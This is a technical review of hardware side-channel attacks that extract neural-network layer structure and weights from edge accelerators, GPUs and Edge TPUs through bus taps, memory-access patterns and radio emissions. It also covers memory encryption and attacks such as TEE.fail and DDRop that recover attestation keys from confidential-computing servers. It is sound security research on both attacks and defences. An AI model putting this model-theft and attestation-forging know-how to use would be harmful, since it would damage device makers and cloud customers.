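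Jain and colleagues report no measurable effect on inference speed. The extra traffic slows loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or about 0.03 seconds for a 25 MB model, and each reshuffle of the memory takes 1.5 to 3 seconds. The reshuffling pause would be a more serious problem on a drone or a car, although the maker could limit reshuffling to startup. The extra traffic would presumably also use some of the battery.

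The defence worked well against an attacker who had copied the GPU's memory. Jain and colleagues reassembled up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without the defence, but could not reassemble even 64 MB in that time when it was in use.

Their evidence against Hermes is much weaker. They simulated the traffic instead of tapping a real link, and used one small classifier that sorted pictures into two categories. Shuffling the addresses lowered the copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. However, the simulation recorded only the order, size and timing of data transfers. The attack by Zhu and colleagues also read the commands that start each kernel, and these contain the addresses of the weights. A shuffled address in such a command would still lead to the right weights.

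Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these commands could reveal the order of the layers, but say that modern language-model software records the sequence of kernels once and then replays it, so the individual commands no longer cross the link. However, the GPU presumably has to receive that sequence at some point, and an attacker who records from startup might capture it. Edge software also may not record and replay kernels at all.

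Shuffling may also hide less in an image classifier than in a language model, which has dozens of layers of the same shape. An attacker can identify ResNet-50's first and last layers, for example, by their sizes alone. If the attacker has the device, they can test an uncertain arrangement by checking whether the copy gives the same outputs as the original model.

Jain and colleagues say that they aim to make theft harder, and that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover some data. They chose not to rely on encryption partly because of a 10–20% slowdown, well above the 1–3% that Asad and Grunseid measured on newer GPUs. They also objected that confidential computing leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* confirms this for the H100 but reports that the later B100 encrypts its memory. The case for CloakLM is therefore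 strongest on hardware that cannot encrypt its traffic, which includes many devices already in use.

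## Hua et al., DeepSniffer and TPUXtract: finding the layer structure when the data cannot be read

Encryption would stop the Hermes attack from reading the weights, but an attacker with a tap could still see when the processor uses its memory, which addresses it uses and how much data it moves. In 2018 Hua and colleagues showed that this information is enough to narrow a network's layer structure to a short list of candidates. Their attacker can feed pictures to an accelerator and record its accesses to off-chip memory, but cannot read the encrypted contents. The attacker still has to train a copy, either on their own labelled data or on input-output pairs from the victim.

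### Where one layer ends and the next begins

During an inference, the accelerator only reads the weights and the input image, but it writes feature maps in one layer and reads them in a later one. When it starts reading addresses that it has just written, one layer has finished and the next has begun.

In the camera example, the first layer reads the picture and about 9 kB of weights, then writes 0.8 MB of activations. If the activations go to DRAM, the attacker sees the accelerator write 0.8 MB to one block of addresses and read the same block soon afterwards. Shortcut connections appear as reads of a block that the accelerator wrote several layers earlier.

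The amounts of data then limit what each layer can be. For a convolutional layer, the attacker can count three things:

- input values: *W*ᵢₙ² × *D*ᵢₙ
- output values: *W*ₒᵤₜ² × *D*ₒᵤₜ
- weights: *F*² × *D*ᵢₙ × *D*ₒᵤₜ

Here *W* is the width of a square feature map, *D* is the number of maps, and *F* is the width of the filters. The attacker knows the size of the picture, and each layer's output is the next layer's input, so they can work through the network from the beginning. The widths must also be consistent with each other, because the filter's size and the distance it moves at each step determine the output's width.

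### Twenty-four versions of AlexNet

These constraints often leave more than one answer. Hua and colleagues tried the method on AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and found two possible designs for its second layer:

| | AlexNet's real second layer | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | 256, each 5 × 5 | 64, each 10 × 10 |
| Weights | 5 × 5 × 96 × 256 = 614,400 | 10 × 10 × 96 × 64 = 614,400 |
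| Output after any pooling | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 |
| Multiplications | 448 million | 415 million |

Both designs read and write exactly the same amount of data. Timing doesn't help much either, since the amounts of arithmetic differ by only about 8%.

The first layer also had two possible designs, and the fifth had six. The third layer's design depended on the second's, and the fourth had only one option, so there were 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 candidates. Hua and colleagues trained them and got accuracies from 46.5% to 58.8%. The real AlexNet structure reached 57.3%, and three of the wrong ones did slightly better. An attacker who chose the most accurate candidate would therefore get a good classifier with the wrong structure, which is enough for someone who only wants accuracy.

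SqueezeNet, a smaller and more recent network, has many more layers, with so many valid combinations that testing them all would take a lot of computation. But it consists mostly of repeated blocks called fire modules, and when Hua and colleagues assumed that these all had the same design, only nine candidates remained. After just three epochs (passes through the training data), the candidates already differed clearly in accuracy, so an attacker could drop the weak ones early. The nine short runs take 27 epochs in total, while SqueezeNet's designers used about 70 to train the network once.

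The method relies on seeing all the traffic between the accelerator and its memory. An accelerator that keeps some feature maps on the chip would hide the boundaries between those layers. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* cites the 24 AlexNet candidates as an example of how many possibilities such attacks leave. It also notes that attacks on ordinary processors don't directly apply to dataflow accelerators, whose processing units can pass data to each other without going through memory.

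### What skipped zeros give away

ReLU turns many activations into zeros. Some accelerators save time and memory traffic by not writing these zeros, so the number of writes depends on the data. Hua and colleagues found that even an attacker who sees only the writes can learn something about the weights from this number.

The two-input neuron from earlier computes 2*a* − *b* + 3 and then applies ReLU. If the attacker keeps *a* at 0 and slowly raises *b*, the output stays positive until *b* reaches 3, when it becomes zero and the write disappears. At that point, three times *b*'s weight plus the bias equals zero, so *b*'s weight is −1/3 of the bias. If the attacker instead keeps *b* at 0 and lowers *a*, the write disappears when *a* reaches −1.5, so *a*'s weight is 2/3 of the bias.

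The attacker now knows the ratio of each weight to the bias but not their actual sizes, because a neuron that computes 4*a* − 2*b* + 6 would switch off at the same points. The method would still reduce the 148 unknowns in a first-layer ResNet-50 filter (147 weights and a bias) to one. Deeper layers are presumably harder, since the attacker can't set their inputs directly.

Skipping zeros can also reveal the network's answer. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) inferred the outputs of networks that skip unimportant calculations, using only their memory accesses. If a device encrypts its scores and never displays them, such guesses could give the attacker labels for training a copy. The maker can prevent both leaks by writing every value, including the zeros, but then loses the savings from skipping them.

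### DeepSniffer: recognising layers like words

Counting the data transferred works less well on a graphics processor. Its caches absorb part of the traffic, so the attacker doesn't see the full size of each layer. One layer can also run as ten or more separate kernels, and the software may choose different kernels for the same type of layer. According to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, a typical network runs as 65 to 1,500 kernels, which makes it hard to count the layers.

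That preprint became *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which treats the problem as a kind of speech recognition. The attacker opens one device and hopes to use the results against every other device with the same model. They monitor the link between the two processors to learn when each kernel starts and finishes, and the GPU's memory bus to learn how much the kernel reads and writes, and at which addresses. They don't need the data, which cross this type of bus at a higher rate than addresses and are harder to record.

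Guesses of a kernel's layer type from these measurements alone were wrong about 30% of the time on average, and more than half the time for deeper networks. Hu and colleagues improved on this by also using the order of the layers. For example, a fully connected layer seldom comes straight after a convolutional one, because two such steps in a row are of little use without something like ReLU between them. The software learned which orders are common from 8,500 randomly generated networks, using a fifth of them to check its progress, and then picked the most likely sequence of layers for each victim.

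The error rate is the number of layers the attacker would have to add, remove or change to correct the sequence, divided by the number of layers in the true sequence. A rate of 0.04 means four corrections per hundred layers.

| Victim | What the attacker sees | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Times and amounts of data | 0.020 |
| VGG19 | Times and amounts of data | 0.017 |
| ResNet34 | The same, plus addresses | 0.040 |
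| ResNet101 | The same, plus addresses | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | The same, plus addresses | 0.068 |
| NASNet-large | The same, plus addresses | 0.144 |

The software needs the addresses mainly to find out how the layers connect. As in the attack by Hua and colleagues, it looks for layers that read what an earlier layer wrote. It needs only part of each feature map for this, so the caches are less of a problem.

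Layer sizes are less certain. ReLU kernels read nearly all of their input from memory, so their traffic shows how large the neighbouring feature maps are. Several combinations of filter size and number of maps may still fit, and Hu and colleagues picked some at random.

The experiments ran on an NVIDIA K40 graphics card. Counters built into the GPU, rather than a tap, supplied the times and amounts of data that a tap would have recorded. A tap's recording might be noisier, but the method still worked fairly well with added noise. Its error rate rose from 0.08 to 0.16 when random errors in the measurements grew from 5% to 30%. Hu and colleagues left tests on mobile GPUs, which many edge devices use, for later work.

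### How much the structure helps

Knowing the layer structure may do little to help an attacker make an accurate copy, since Knockoff Nets worked about as well when the copy had a different design from the original. It is more useful to an attacker who wants to fool the victim model with adversarial inputs.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a ResNet18. The attacker trained four substitute networks, altered pictures until the substitutes gave a particular wrong answer, and showed the pictures to the victim. The attack succeeded only if the victim gave the same wrong answer.

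| Design of the four substitutes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A mix of public designs | 14.6% |
| VGG networks | 18.1% |
| DenseNet networks | 25.5% |
| Larger ResNets | 43% |
| Structures recovered from the victim | 75.9% |

Hu and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 14.6–25.5% to 75.9%. The 43% is arguably a fairer baseline, because ResNets are so common that an attacker would probably try them anyway. The victim, ResNet18, was also a public design, so an attacker could have included it among the guesses. The recovered structure would be most useful against a network whose design was secret.

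All the substitutes needed training before the attacker could use them. For a maker's private task, that means collecting suitable pictures and the victim model's outputs for them. Knowing the structure still saves the attacker from finding a design by trial and error. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier method that took 40 GPU-days to find the design of a seven-layer network from its outputs, even though the attacker already knew the number and types of layers.

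Knowing the structure also helps an attacker calculate the weights. The least-squares method from the scan-chain research, for instance, requires the attacker to know which numbers are a layer's inputs and which are its outputs.

### Hiding the access pattern

A maker can try to hide the addresses, the amounts of data or the layers themselves. Shuffling the addresses alone hides little. *NeuroPlug* (2024) points out that shuffling leaves the number of accesses unchanged and preserves the average distance between a write and the read that follows it. The chip also needs a table of the new addresses, which is too large to store easily on the chip.

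*SparseLock* (2023) describes a design called DNNCloak that calculates the new addresses with a small cipher, which adds little overhead. But if the cipher maps each address to the same new address throughout an inference, an observer can still tell when the chip reads a block it wrote earlier. DNNCloak therefore also disguises the layers.

Oblivious RAM goes further by replacing each access with many, which hides whether two accesses involve the same data. According to *SparseLock*, reading one address takes at least log *N* accesses, where *N* is the total number of addresses. If the camera's 25 MB of weights are split into 64-byte blocks, there are about 390,000 of them, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 19. *NeuroUnlock* (2022) puts the actual delay at about ten times normal, and Hu and colleagues give a similar figure for the extra traffic. At that rate, the camera would have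 to move 7.5 GB per second instead of 750 MB just to load its weights.

Even then, a layer that needs ten times as much data still causes about ten times as many accesses and usually takes longer. The AlexNet and VGG19 results show how much an attacker can learn from this, because the attacker in those tests had no addresses. Oblivious RAM would hide the shortcuts in a ResNet, but that doesn't help a network without shortcuts, whose layers simply follow one another.

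Dummy accesses can disguise the amount of memory traffic, but a small random number of them does little, as the noise tests showed. Hu and colleagues instead suggest fake reads of recently written data, which might mislead an attacker about how the layers connect.

A more thorough approach adds dummy accesses until every layer has the same number, but *NeuroPlug* notes that this slows the device considerably. ResNet-50, for example, has 54 layers with weights, counting those in its shortcuts, and the largest has about 2.4 million weights. If every layer loaded as much data as the largest, the camera would load about 127 MB per picture instead of 25 MB. The maker would also have to make every layer take equally long, or an attacker could still identify the layers from their timing.

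#### Disguising the layers in software

These defences mostly require new hardware. *NeurObfuscator* (2021) instead changes the network so that it runs as a different set of layers but gives the same answers. For example, software can split a layer with 64 filters into two layers with 32 filters each and join their outputs, so the attacker sees two small layers instead of the original one. This works on existing devices, though the added layers take time to run.

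*NeuroUnlock* responded with a method for undoing such disguises. *ObfuNAS* (2022) argues that the attacker may not need to undo them, because a disguised structure is still a working network design and, once trained, can match or exceed the original's accuracy. *ObfuNAS* therefore takes into account how well a disguised structure would perform after training. This would protect against an attacker who relies on the recovered structure, but not against one who trains a public design on the victim's answers.

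### TPUXtract: layer settings from radio emission

A bus tap can record little from a chip that keeps its weights and activations on the chip, but the chip still emits radio waves as it computes. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, used these emissions to recover the layer settings of networks on Google's Edge TPU. The attacker doesn't need to see the network's outputs or know how the chip works inside, but does need to run their own models on the same kind of chip. According to NC State's announcement of the research, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, the attacker needs a second device with the same specifications.

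The attack recovers one layer at a time. The attacker records the victim's emissions during an inference, then runs every plausible version of the first layer on a device they control and compares the recordings. The search covers 5,528 versions:

| Type of layer | Versions |
|---|---|
| Convolutional | 432 |
| Depthwise convolutional (each filter reads only one map) | 48 |
| Pooling | 48 |
| Fully connected | 5,000 |

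The closest match becomes the first layer of the copy. The attacker then tries each possible second layer after it, compares again, and repeats this for each later layer until the end of the victim's recording.

The order matters because earlier layers affect the emissions of later ones. The same pooling layer gives a different signal after a convolutional layer with 32 filters than after one with 8, because it has more maps to process. An attacker who recorded every two-layer combination in advance would need about 31 million recordings. Working through the layers in order takes only 5,528 recordings per layer, and it works on networks the attacker has never seen.

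TPUXtract takes about three hours per layer, nearly all of it spent making the comparison recordings. Kurian and colleagues count 75 layers in ResNet-50, so recovering its structure would take a little over nine days. The largest network they tested has 242 layers and would take about a month. An attacker could save time by trying the most likely settings first.

On average, the attack got 99.91% of the settings right across 18 networks for tasks such as recognising objects and estimating people's poses. It made no errors on 14 of them. In another, it gave a count of 963 units for a fully connected layer that had 965. If this was the output layer, anyone who could see the network's output scores could correct the mistake by counting them.

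The announcement describes the result as recreating a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. That could mislead readers, because the figure measures how accurately the attack recovered the layer settings, not how often the copy gives correct answers. The attack recovered no weights, so the attacker would still have to train the network, which would do no better than guessing with random weights.

The figure also leaves out some of the connections. When two branches of a network meet, the emissions show that they have joined and which layer ran just before, but not where the other branch came from. Kurian and colleagues found a way to identify that branch's source when the network adds the branches together, but it requires setting some of the victim's weights to zero, a step they left to other techniques. The method doesn't work when the network places the branches side by side. In their tests,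 they assumed the attacker had guessed the connections correctly. *DeepSniffer* has roughly the opposite strengths, since addresses reveal the connections but leave the exact sizes uncertain.

Kurian and colleagues suggest several defences, including inserting dummy operations at random moments, changing the order of layers, and running other work on the chip during inference. These would make the recordings harder to match but would also use extra time or power, and Kurian and colleagues did not measure how much. An attacker who owns the device could also record the same picture many times and average out some of the disturbance.

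### BarraCUDA: weights from the same kind of signal

Emissions can also reveal weights, but with far more effort. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered some of the weights of the image classifier EfficientNet-B0 from two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. Their attacker already knows the layer structure, so an attack like this would come after one that recovers it. The attacker also has an identical device for finding out when each weight affects the signal.

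The attack works because the GPU can't add up all of a filter's products at once, so it keeps a running total and adds a few at a time. Suppose the total is 12 and the next input is 3. If the next weight is 1, the total becomes 15 and two of its binary digits change (01100 to 01111). If the weight is 2, the total becomes 18 and four digits change (01100 to 10010). More changes tend to produce a stronger signal. The attacker calculates the expected number of changes for every possible weight and many different inputs, then chooses the weight whose predicted changes best match the recordings. The attacker then uses that weight to calculate the next total and moves on to the next weight.

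One recording contains far too much noise for this, so the attacker needs millions:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers recovered | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Days to collect them | 10 | 1 |
| Minutes to calculate each weight | 6 | 5 |

*BarraCUDA* reconstructed model parameters with high accuracy, as Mohammadi and colleagues write, but it recovered only some of the network's millions of parameters. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years. The work divides easily among many computers, and Horvath and colleagues say that a well-funded company or state would have the means for a full extraction, though they did not.

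A single 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, but in deeper layers the Orin Nano adds four products at once, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which makes about 4.3 billion combinations. Horvath and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using only recordings in which three of the four inputs are zero. ReLU produces many zeros, so this may be possible, but they had not shown that it works in deep layers.

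If the attack recovered every weight and bias, the attacker would have a working copy without any training. With only the first two layers, they would still have to train the rest. Someone who just wants a model that performs the same task would probably do better to collect the device's answers and train a copy on those.

Shielding the device weakens its emissions, but an owner can remove the shield. Shuffling the order of the multiplications protects better, because the attacker no longer knows which weight the GPU is using at a given moment. Masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation and removes their effect at the end, breaks the link between the signal and the real values. Shuffling and masking both slow the network.

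Horvath and colleagues also suggest starting each running total at the filter's bias instead of at zero. An attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of 16-bit combinations to about four billion. This doesn't work for the 8-bit networks because their biases are in a different format. NVIDIA recommended preventing physical access, which doesn't help when the attacker owns the device.

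### Protecting Edge TPUs already in use

The Edge TPU can't shuffle its multiplications, because its design is fixed and its programs can't branch as they run. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group as *TPUXtract*, changes the model instead. The maker trains several versions of each layer, with different weights, so that any combination of versions gives good answers. The device picks a version of each layer at random for every picture, so the attacker's recordings no longer all come from the same weights.

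The defence is slow because the chip can't choose between versions of a convolutional layer. It calculates all of them, multiplies the output of the version needed by 1 and the others by 0, and adds up the results. The researchers used three versions of the first two layers of an EfficientNet, which *BarraCUDA* had attacked. Accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 87.1%, but the time for each picture rose from 19.5 to 62.0 milliseconds. That cuts the maximum rate from 51 pictures a second to 16, too few for the 30-per-second camera in the earlier examples.

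Protecting more layers also takes more memory. In a smaller network, storing two versions of every layer roughly doubled the model's size. If the same happened to the 5.5 MB EfficientNet, it would no longer fit in the chip's 8 MB or so of memory for weights. Some weights would then have to cross the link for every picture, and a tap could record them there unless the maker encrypted them.

The researchers did not try to steal weights from a protected model. They used a standard test that compares recordings of one fixed input with recordings of random inputs:

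*t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁²/*N*₁ + *σ*₂²/*N*₂)

where *μ* is the average signal in each group, *σ*² is its variance and *N* is the number of recordings. By convention, a score above 4.5 in either direction means that the device leaks information. Random switching increases the variance and so lowers the score.

In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer lowered the second layer's highest score from 312 to 101. The first layer's highest score barely changed, from 155 to 152, probably because the input affects the signal there. With eight much more varied versions, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, but the first layer's still reached 42.

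This last test used 20,000 recordings, compared with 100,000 in the earlier ones. If the averages and variances stay the same, a hundred times as many recordings give a score ten times as high. A layer that scores 4.5 with 20,000 recordings would therefore score 45 with two million, and *BarraCUDA* needed more recordings than that for some of its 8-bit weights. The defence makes an attacker collect more recordings, but someone who owns the device can leave it running for as long as that takes.

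It also does not hide the structure, because its designers assume that the attacker already knows the layers. A maker who also wanted to hide the layers would need something like the dummy operations suggested in *TPUXtract*, which would reduce speed further.

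## SEAL and TEE.fail: encrypting memory traffic, and what a tap still learns

A device maker can stop a tap from reading the weights, without changing the network, by having the processor encrypt whatever it writes to off-chip memory and decrypt it when reading it back. The key never leaves the chip, so the wires carry only ciphertext, which looks like random numbers to anyone without the key. The main difficulty is speed, because an accelerator can move data much faster than its encryption hardware can process it. Less demanding encryption schemes also leave some patterns visible, and in 2025 researchers with a home-made tap used such patterns to extract secret keys from servers.

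### Addresses and counters

A processor may need any part of its memory at any moment, so it has to encrypt memory in small pieces. In a technical paper on its server processors, Intel (2026) describes a standard method called AES-XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. The ciphertext of each block depends on the key, the data and the address, so identical blocks at different addresses have different ciphertexts. But if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext.

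Counter-based encryption avoids these repeats. The chip keeps a counter, or version number, for each piece of memory and raises it at every write. It encrypts the address together with the version number to produce a pad, which is a string of random-looking bits, and combines the pad with the data. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the formula as

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(address, version number)

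where ⊕ flips each bit of the data wherever the pad has a 1. If the data are 1011 and the pad is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101, and applying the same pad again gives back 1011. The next time the chip writes 1011 to that address, the version number is different, so the pad might be 1100 and the ciphertext 0111. The version numbers themselves can stay readable, because nobody can calculate the pad without the key.

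The chip can also save time by calculating the pad while it waits for the data to arrive. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* reports that ordinary processors lose only about 5% of their speed this way. However, the version numbers take up memory, commonly 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, which would add 3.1 MB to the camera's 25 MB of weights.

### Detecting changed and outdated data

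Encryption alone doesn't detect changes to memory. An attacker who can write to the bus could overwrite some of the encrypted weights with noise and see which of the model's answers change. To detect this, the chip calculates a short code, called a message authentication code, from each block of data, its address, its version number and a secret key. It stores the code in memory, recalculates it when it reads the block, and rejects the block if the two codes differ.

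In a replay attack, the attacker gets past the check by putting back an old block with its old code and version number, which still match each other. With a neural network, this could let the attacker feed a later layer the activations from an earlier picture. The usual defence is a tree of codes, in which each code covers several below it. The top of the tree is a single value kept on the chip, and an old block no longer matches it.

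The tree uses extra bandwidth, because checking one block can require fetching a code from every level. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, first published by Intel in 2021, that each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight. At that rate, the camera's weights would need about seven levels and a server with 1 TB of memory about twelve. Intel had used such a tree in its earlier processors but left it out of its server design to save memory and time. According to a table in the paper, the new design has no protection against physical tampering or replay.

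Some partial solutions have less overhead. Intel's newer servers can store a code of about 28 bits in the spare memory normally used for correcting errors. This uses no extra bandwidth, but it leaves less room for error correction and doesn't stop replay. *Secure Scattered Memory* replaces the tree with secret sharing, which splits data into parts that reveal nothing on their own. It reports a slowdown of 8 to 10% on ordinary processors, not accelerators, compared with encryption that doesn't prevent replay.

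### Why accelerators lose so much speed

In an ordinary computer, the cipher unit and the memory bus run at similar speeds, but graphics memory is much faster. Zuo and colleagues, who designed SEAL, put it at 160 GB per second or more, compared with about 8 GB per second for a typical cipher unit. They simulated a graphics processor with six cipher units, one for each memory controller. Together the units could encrypt 48 GB per second, about a quarter of the 177 GB per second that the memory could deliver. Encryption reduced the processor's speed on matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, by 45 to 54%.

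Closing the gap would take 23 cipher units instead of six. The published designs that Zuo and colleagues compare each take up 1.1 to 6.6 mm² of chip area and use 0.1 to 6 watts, which would be a heavy burden on a battery-powered drone. Counters also work less well here than in an ordinary processor. On complete networks, fetching them increased memory accesses by 31 to 35%. Keeping more of them on the chip helped only with 1.5 MB of storage, twice the size of the simulated processor's main cache.

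The camera from earlier is less demanding. One 8 GB/s unit could decrypt its 25 MB of weights in about 3 milliseconds, and the camera takes a picture every 33 milliseconds. Activations would add to the decryption time, but full encryption would probably still be fast enough. Selective encryption makes more sense for a car that runs several large networks on a fast graphics processor.

### SEAL: encrypting the most important half

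SEAL saves time by encrypting only about half of each layer. It divides the weights of a convolutional layer into groups, one for each feature map that the layer reads. It adds up the absolute values of the weights in each group and encrypts the groups with the largest totals. Suppose a layer reads four maps and the totals are 9.1, 6.4, 2.2 and 0.8. SEAL encrypts the first two groups and leaves the other two readable, on the grounds that small weights usually have little effect on the output.

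An attacker who can read all of a layer's inputs and outputs could still calculate the hidden weights, as the scan-chain research showed. SEAL therefore also encrypts the first two feature maps, which the hidden weights multiply. It fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the final fully connected layer, because the attacker already knows the input picture and the network's answer.

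Zuo and colleagues argue that the attacker can then work out only the products of hidden activations and hidden weights. If a product is 6, the weight could be 2 and the activation 3, or the other way round. This argument seems incomplete, because if the same hidden activation contributes 6 to one readable output and 12 to another, the second weight must be twice the first. An attacker may need only these ratios, as in the earlier example where two different pairs of weights gave the same output. In a real layer, each output sums many hidden products, so the ratios would be much harder to separate, but the argument doesn't rule out separating them.

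SEAL also stores each counter beside its data, so the chip can fetch both at once. This requires one additional memory chip for every sixteen, as in error-correcting memory. The table lists how much time each scheme added per image in simulations of VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

| What the chip encrypts | Extra time per picture |
|---|---|
| Everything, with or without counters | 39–60% |
| The selected part, without counters or with separate ones | 5–18% |
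| The selected part, with counters beside the data (SEAL) | 5–7% |

If a network takes 25 milliseconds per picture without encryption, full encryption would raise that to between 35 and 40 milliseconds, too slow for thirty pictures a second. SEAL would raise it to about 27 milliseconds.

### How good a copy the readable half allows

To choose how much to encrypt, Zuo and colleagues trained copies of the three networks on CIFAR-10. They assumed the attacker knew the layer structure and had 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that the victim had not been trained on. The attacker made 40,000 more by altering these and collected the victim's labels for them. The attacker then filled in the readable weights, set the hidden ones to random values, and trained only those.

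| Share of weights encrypted | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About 94%, the same as the victim |
| 20% | About 80% |
| 40% or more | About 75% |
| All | About 75% |

Once more than 40% of the weights were encrypted, the readable ones no longer improved the copy's accuracy. They could still help an attacker craft adversarial inputs, so the researchers chose to encrypt 50%. At that level, adversarial inputs prepared on the copy fooled the victim about as often as those prepared on a copy trained without any of the weights, or about 20% of the time.

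SEAL leaves about half of the feature maps readable in most layers, so a tap could record them. The simulated attacker in the test ignored these maps and trained only on the victim's labels. A real attacker could use them to train the copy to match the victim layer by layer, which might produce a much better copy. The simulated attacker also kept the readable weights fixed, although a real one could start from them and adjust them too.

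The 75% also underestimates what queries alone can achieve. The copies started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, and Knockoff Nets copies did about ten percentage points better on the same dataset. The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that encrypting half the weights hindered this particular attacker as much as encrypting all of them.

### SeDA: fewer codes for a predictable workload

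SEAL protects only against reading. *SeDA* (2025) proposes a way for accelerators to detect tampering as well, with less extra traffic than a tree requires. It uses codes for blocks, layers and the whole model. An 8-byte code for every 64 bytes of the camera's weights would add 3.1 MB, or 12.5% of the model's size, while one for each of ResNet-50's 54 layers would add only 432 bytes. However, the chip can't check a layer's code until it has read the whole layer, and by then it may already have used some altered weights.

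Accelerators can also avoid storing most version numbers in memory, because they access it in a predictable order. The weights stay the same during an inference, and the chip typically writes each feature map once per picture. It could therefore calculate a map's version number from the picture's number and the layer's position. *SeDA* describes two earlier designs that use this kind of shortcut. MGX derives version numbers from information already on the chip, and TNPU generates them in an on-chip cache. If an attacker puts back an old feature map, the map fails the check because the chip doesn't rely on a version number stored in memory.

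*SeDA* also reduces the need for extra cipher units. It combines the result from one AES unit with other values that the unit has already calculated, producing enough pads for a wider stretch of data. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) likewise treats the tree's additional memory accesses as a major source of overhead in preventing replay.

### TEE.fail: recognising data without reading them

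Encryption is deterministic if the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. The made-up example below shows four writes and what a tap would record under each scheme.

| Data | Address | Address-based ciphertext | Counter-based ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 83 | 41 |
| 9 | 100 | 27 | 96 |
| 5 | 100 | 83 | 08 |
| 5 | 200 | 61 | 75 |

With address-based encryption, the attacker can see that the first and third writes contained the same data, but not that the data were 5. If they know from another source what the processor wrote the first time, they can recognise that value whenever it is written to the same address, and over time they can build up a dictionary for that address. Counter-based encryption produces a different ciphertext for each write, so the attacker can't match writes this way.

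In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise how they used this weakness against Intel and AMD servers in 2025. The servers offered confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory so that even the server's operator can't read it. The researchers' tap recorded traffic to DDR5, the current type of server memory. They built it from mostly second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could build one. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Their paper, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, describes an attack that used the addresses that stay readable on an encrypted bus.

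The researchers were looking for secret keys. When a processor signs a message, it looks up a series of values in a table, and its key determines which ones. The values were encrypted, but the researchers could tell from the ciphertexts which entries the processor had used, and from that they worked out the key. This gave them the key behind Intel's attestation, the signed evidence that a server is genuine and protects its memory, so they could sign false evidence for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check for confidential computing while running programs without protection, and extracted signing keys from protected software on an AMD server.

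An attacker who can fake attestation could steal a model without decrypting any memory traffic. A company that rents servers may send its weights only to machines that pass attestation. If an unprotected machine passes, the attacker could read the weights the company sends to that machine.

#### What repeats would reveal about a network

The weights are fairly safe from this kind of analysis because they don't change. The processor reads the same ciphertext for every picture, so a repeat gives the attacker no new information. Activations do change, but a 16-byte block can hold sixteen 8-bit activations, with about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, far too many for a complete dictionary. However, many activations are zero, so the most common ciphertext at an address may well be an encrypted block of zeros. Recognizing it would let the attacker see which parts of a feature map were inactive,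 much like the skipped writes in the attack by Hua and colleagues.

Labels could be easier to exploit. Suppose a device never displays its answers but stores each winning label at a fixed address, in a block where nothing else changes. Every picture that the device labels as a bus then produces the same ciphertext. The attacker could train a copy using the ciphertexts as category names, and work out what each one means by looking at the pictures that produced it. Intel suggests that software can add data that changes with each write, which would prevent this but require some extra storage.

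Chuang and colleagues attacked keys rather than neural networks, so their results don't show how well either idea would work. The memory encryption key can also change whenever the server restarts, and an attacker would then have to start a new dictionary.

### Four cheap attacks on server memory

TEE.fail followed two attacks on DDR4, the generation of memory before DDR5. WireTap also recorded repeated ciphertexts. Its equipment cost about $1,000, including the recorder, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven announced the other attack, Battering RAM, which used a circuit board costing less than 50 euros to redirect the processor to the wrong part of memory. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack on DDR5 that makes the memory discard selected writes. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly, so the processor uses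 them as if they were new.

| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the attacker does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records ciphertext | Obtained an Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory accesses | Read and changed protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | Obtained Intel attestation keys and signing keys on AMD |
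| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes | Read a protected machine's memory and forged attestation on Intel |

The two attacks that interfere with memory cost less than the two that record it, probably because they don't need a recorder that can keep up with the bus. They exploit the lack of replay protection, while WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption. A design with version numbers and a tree would address both weaknesses. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel's earlier processors avoided deterministic encryption but protected at most 512 MB of memory, and that Intel adopted it to protect up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it can't fix existing processors with an update.

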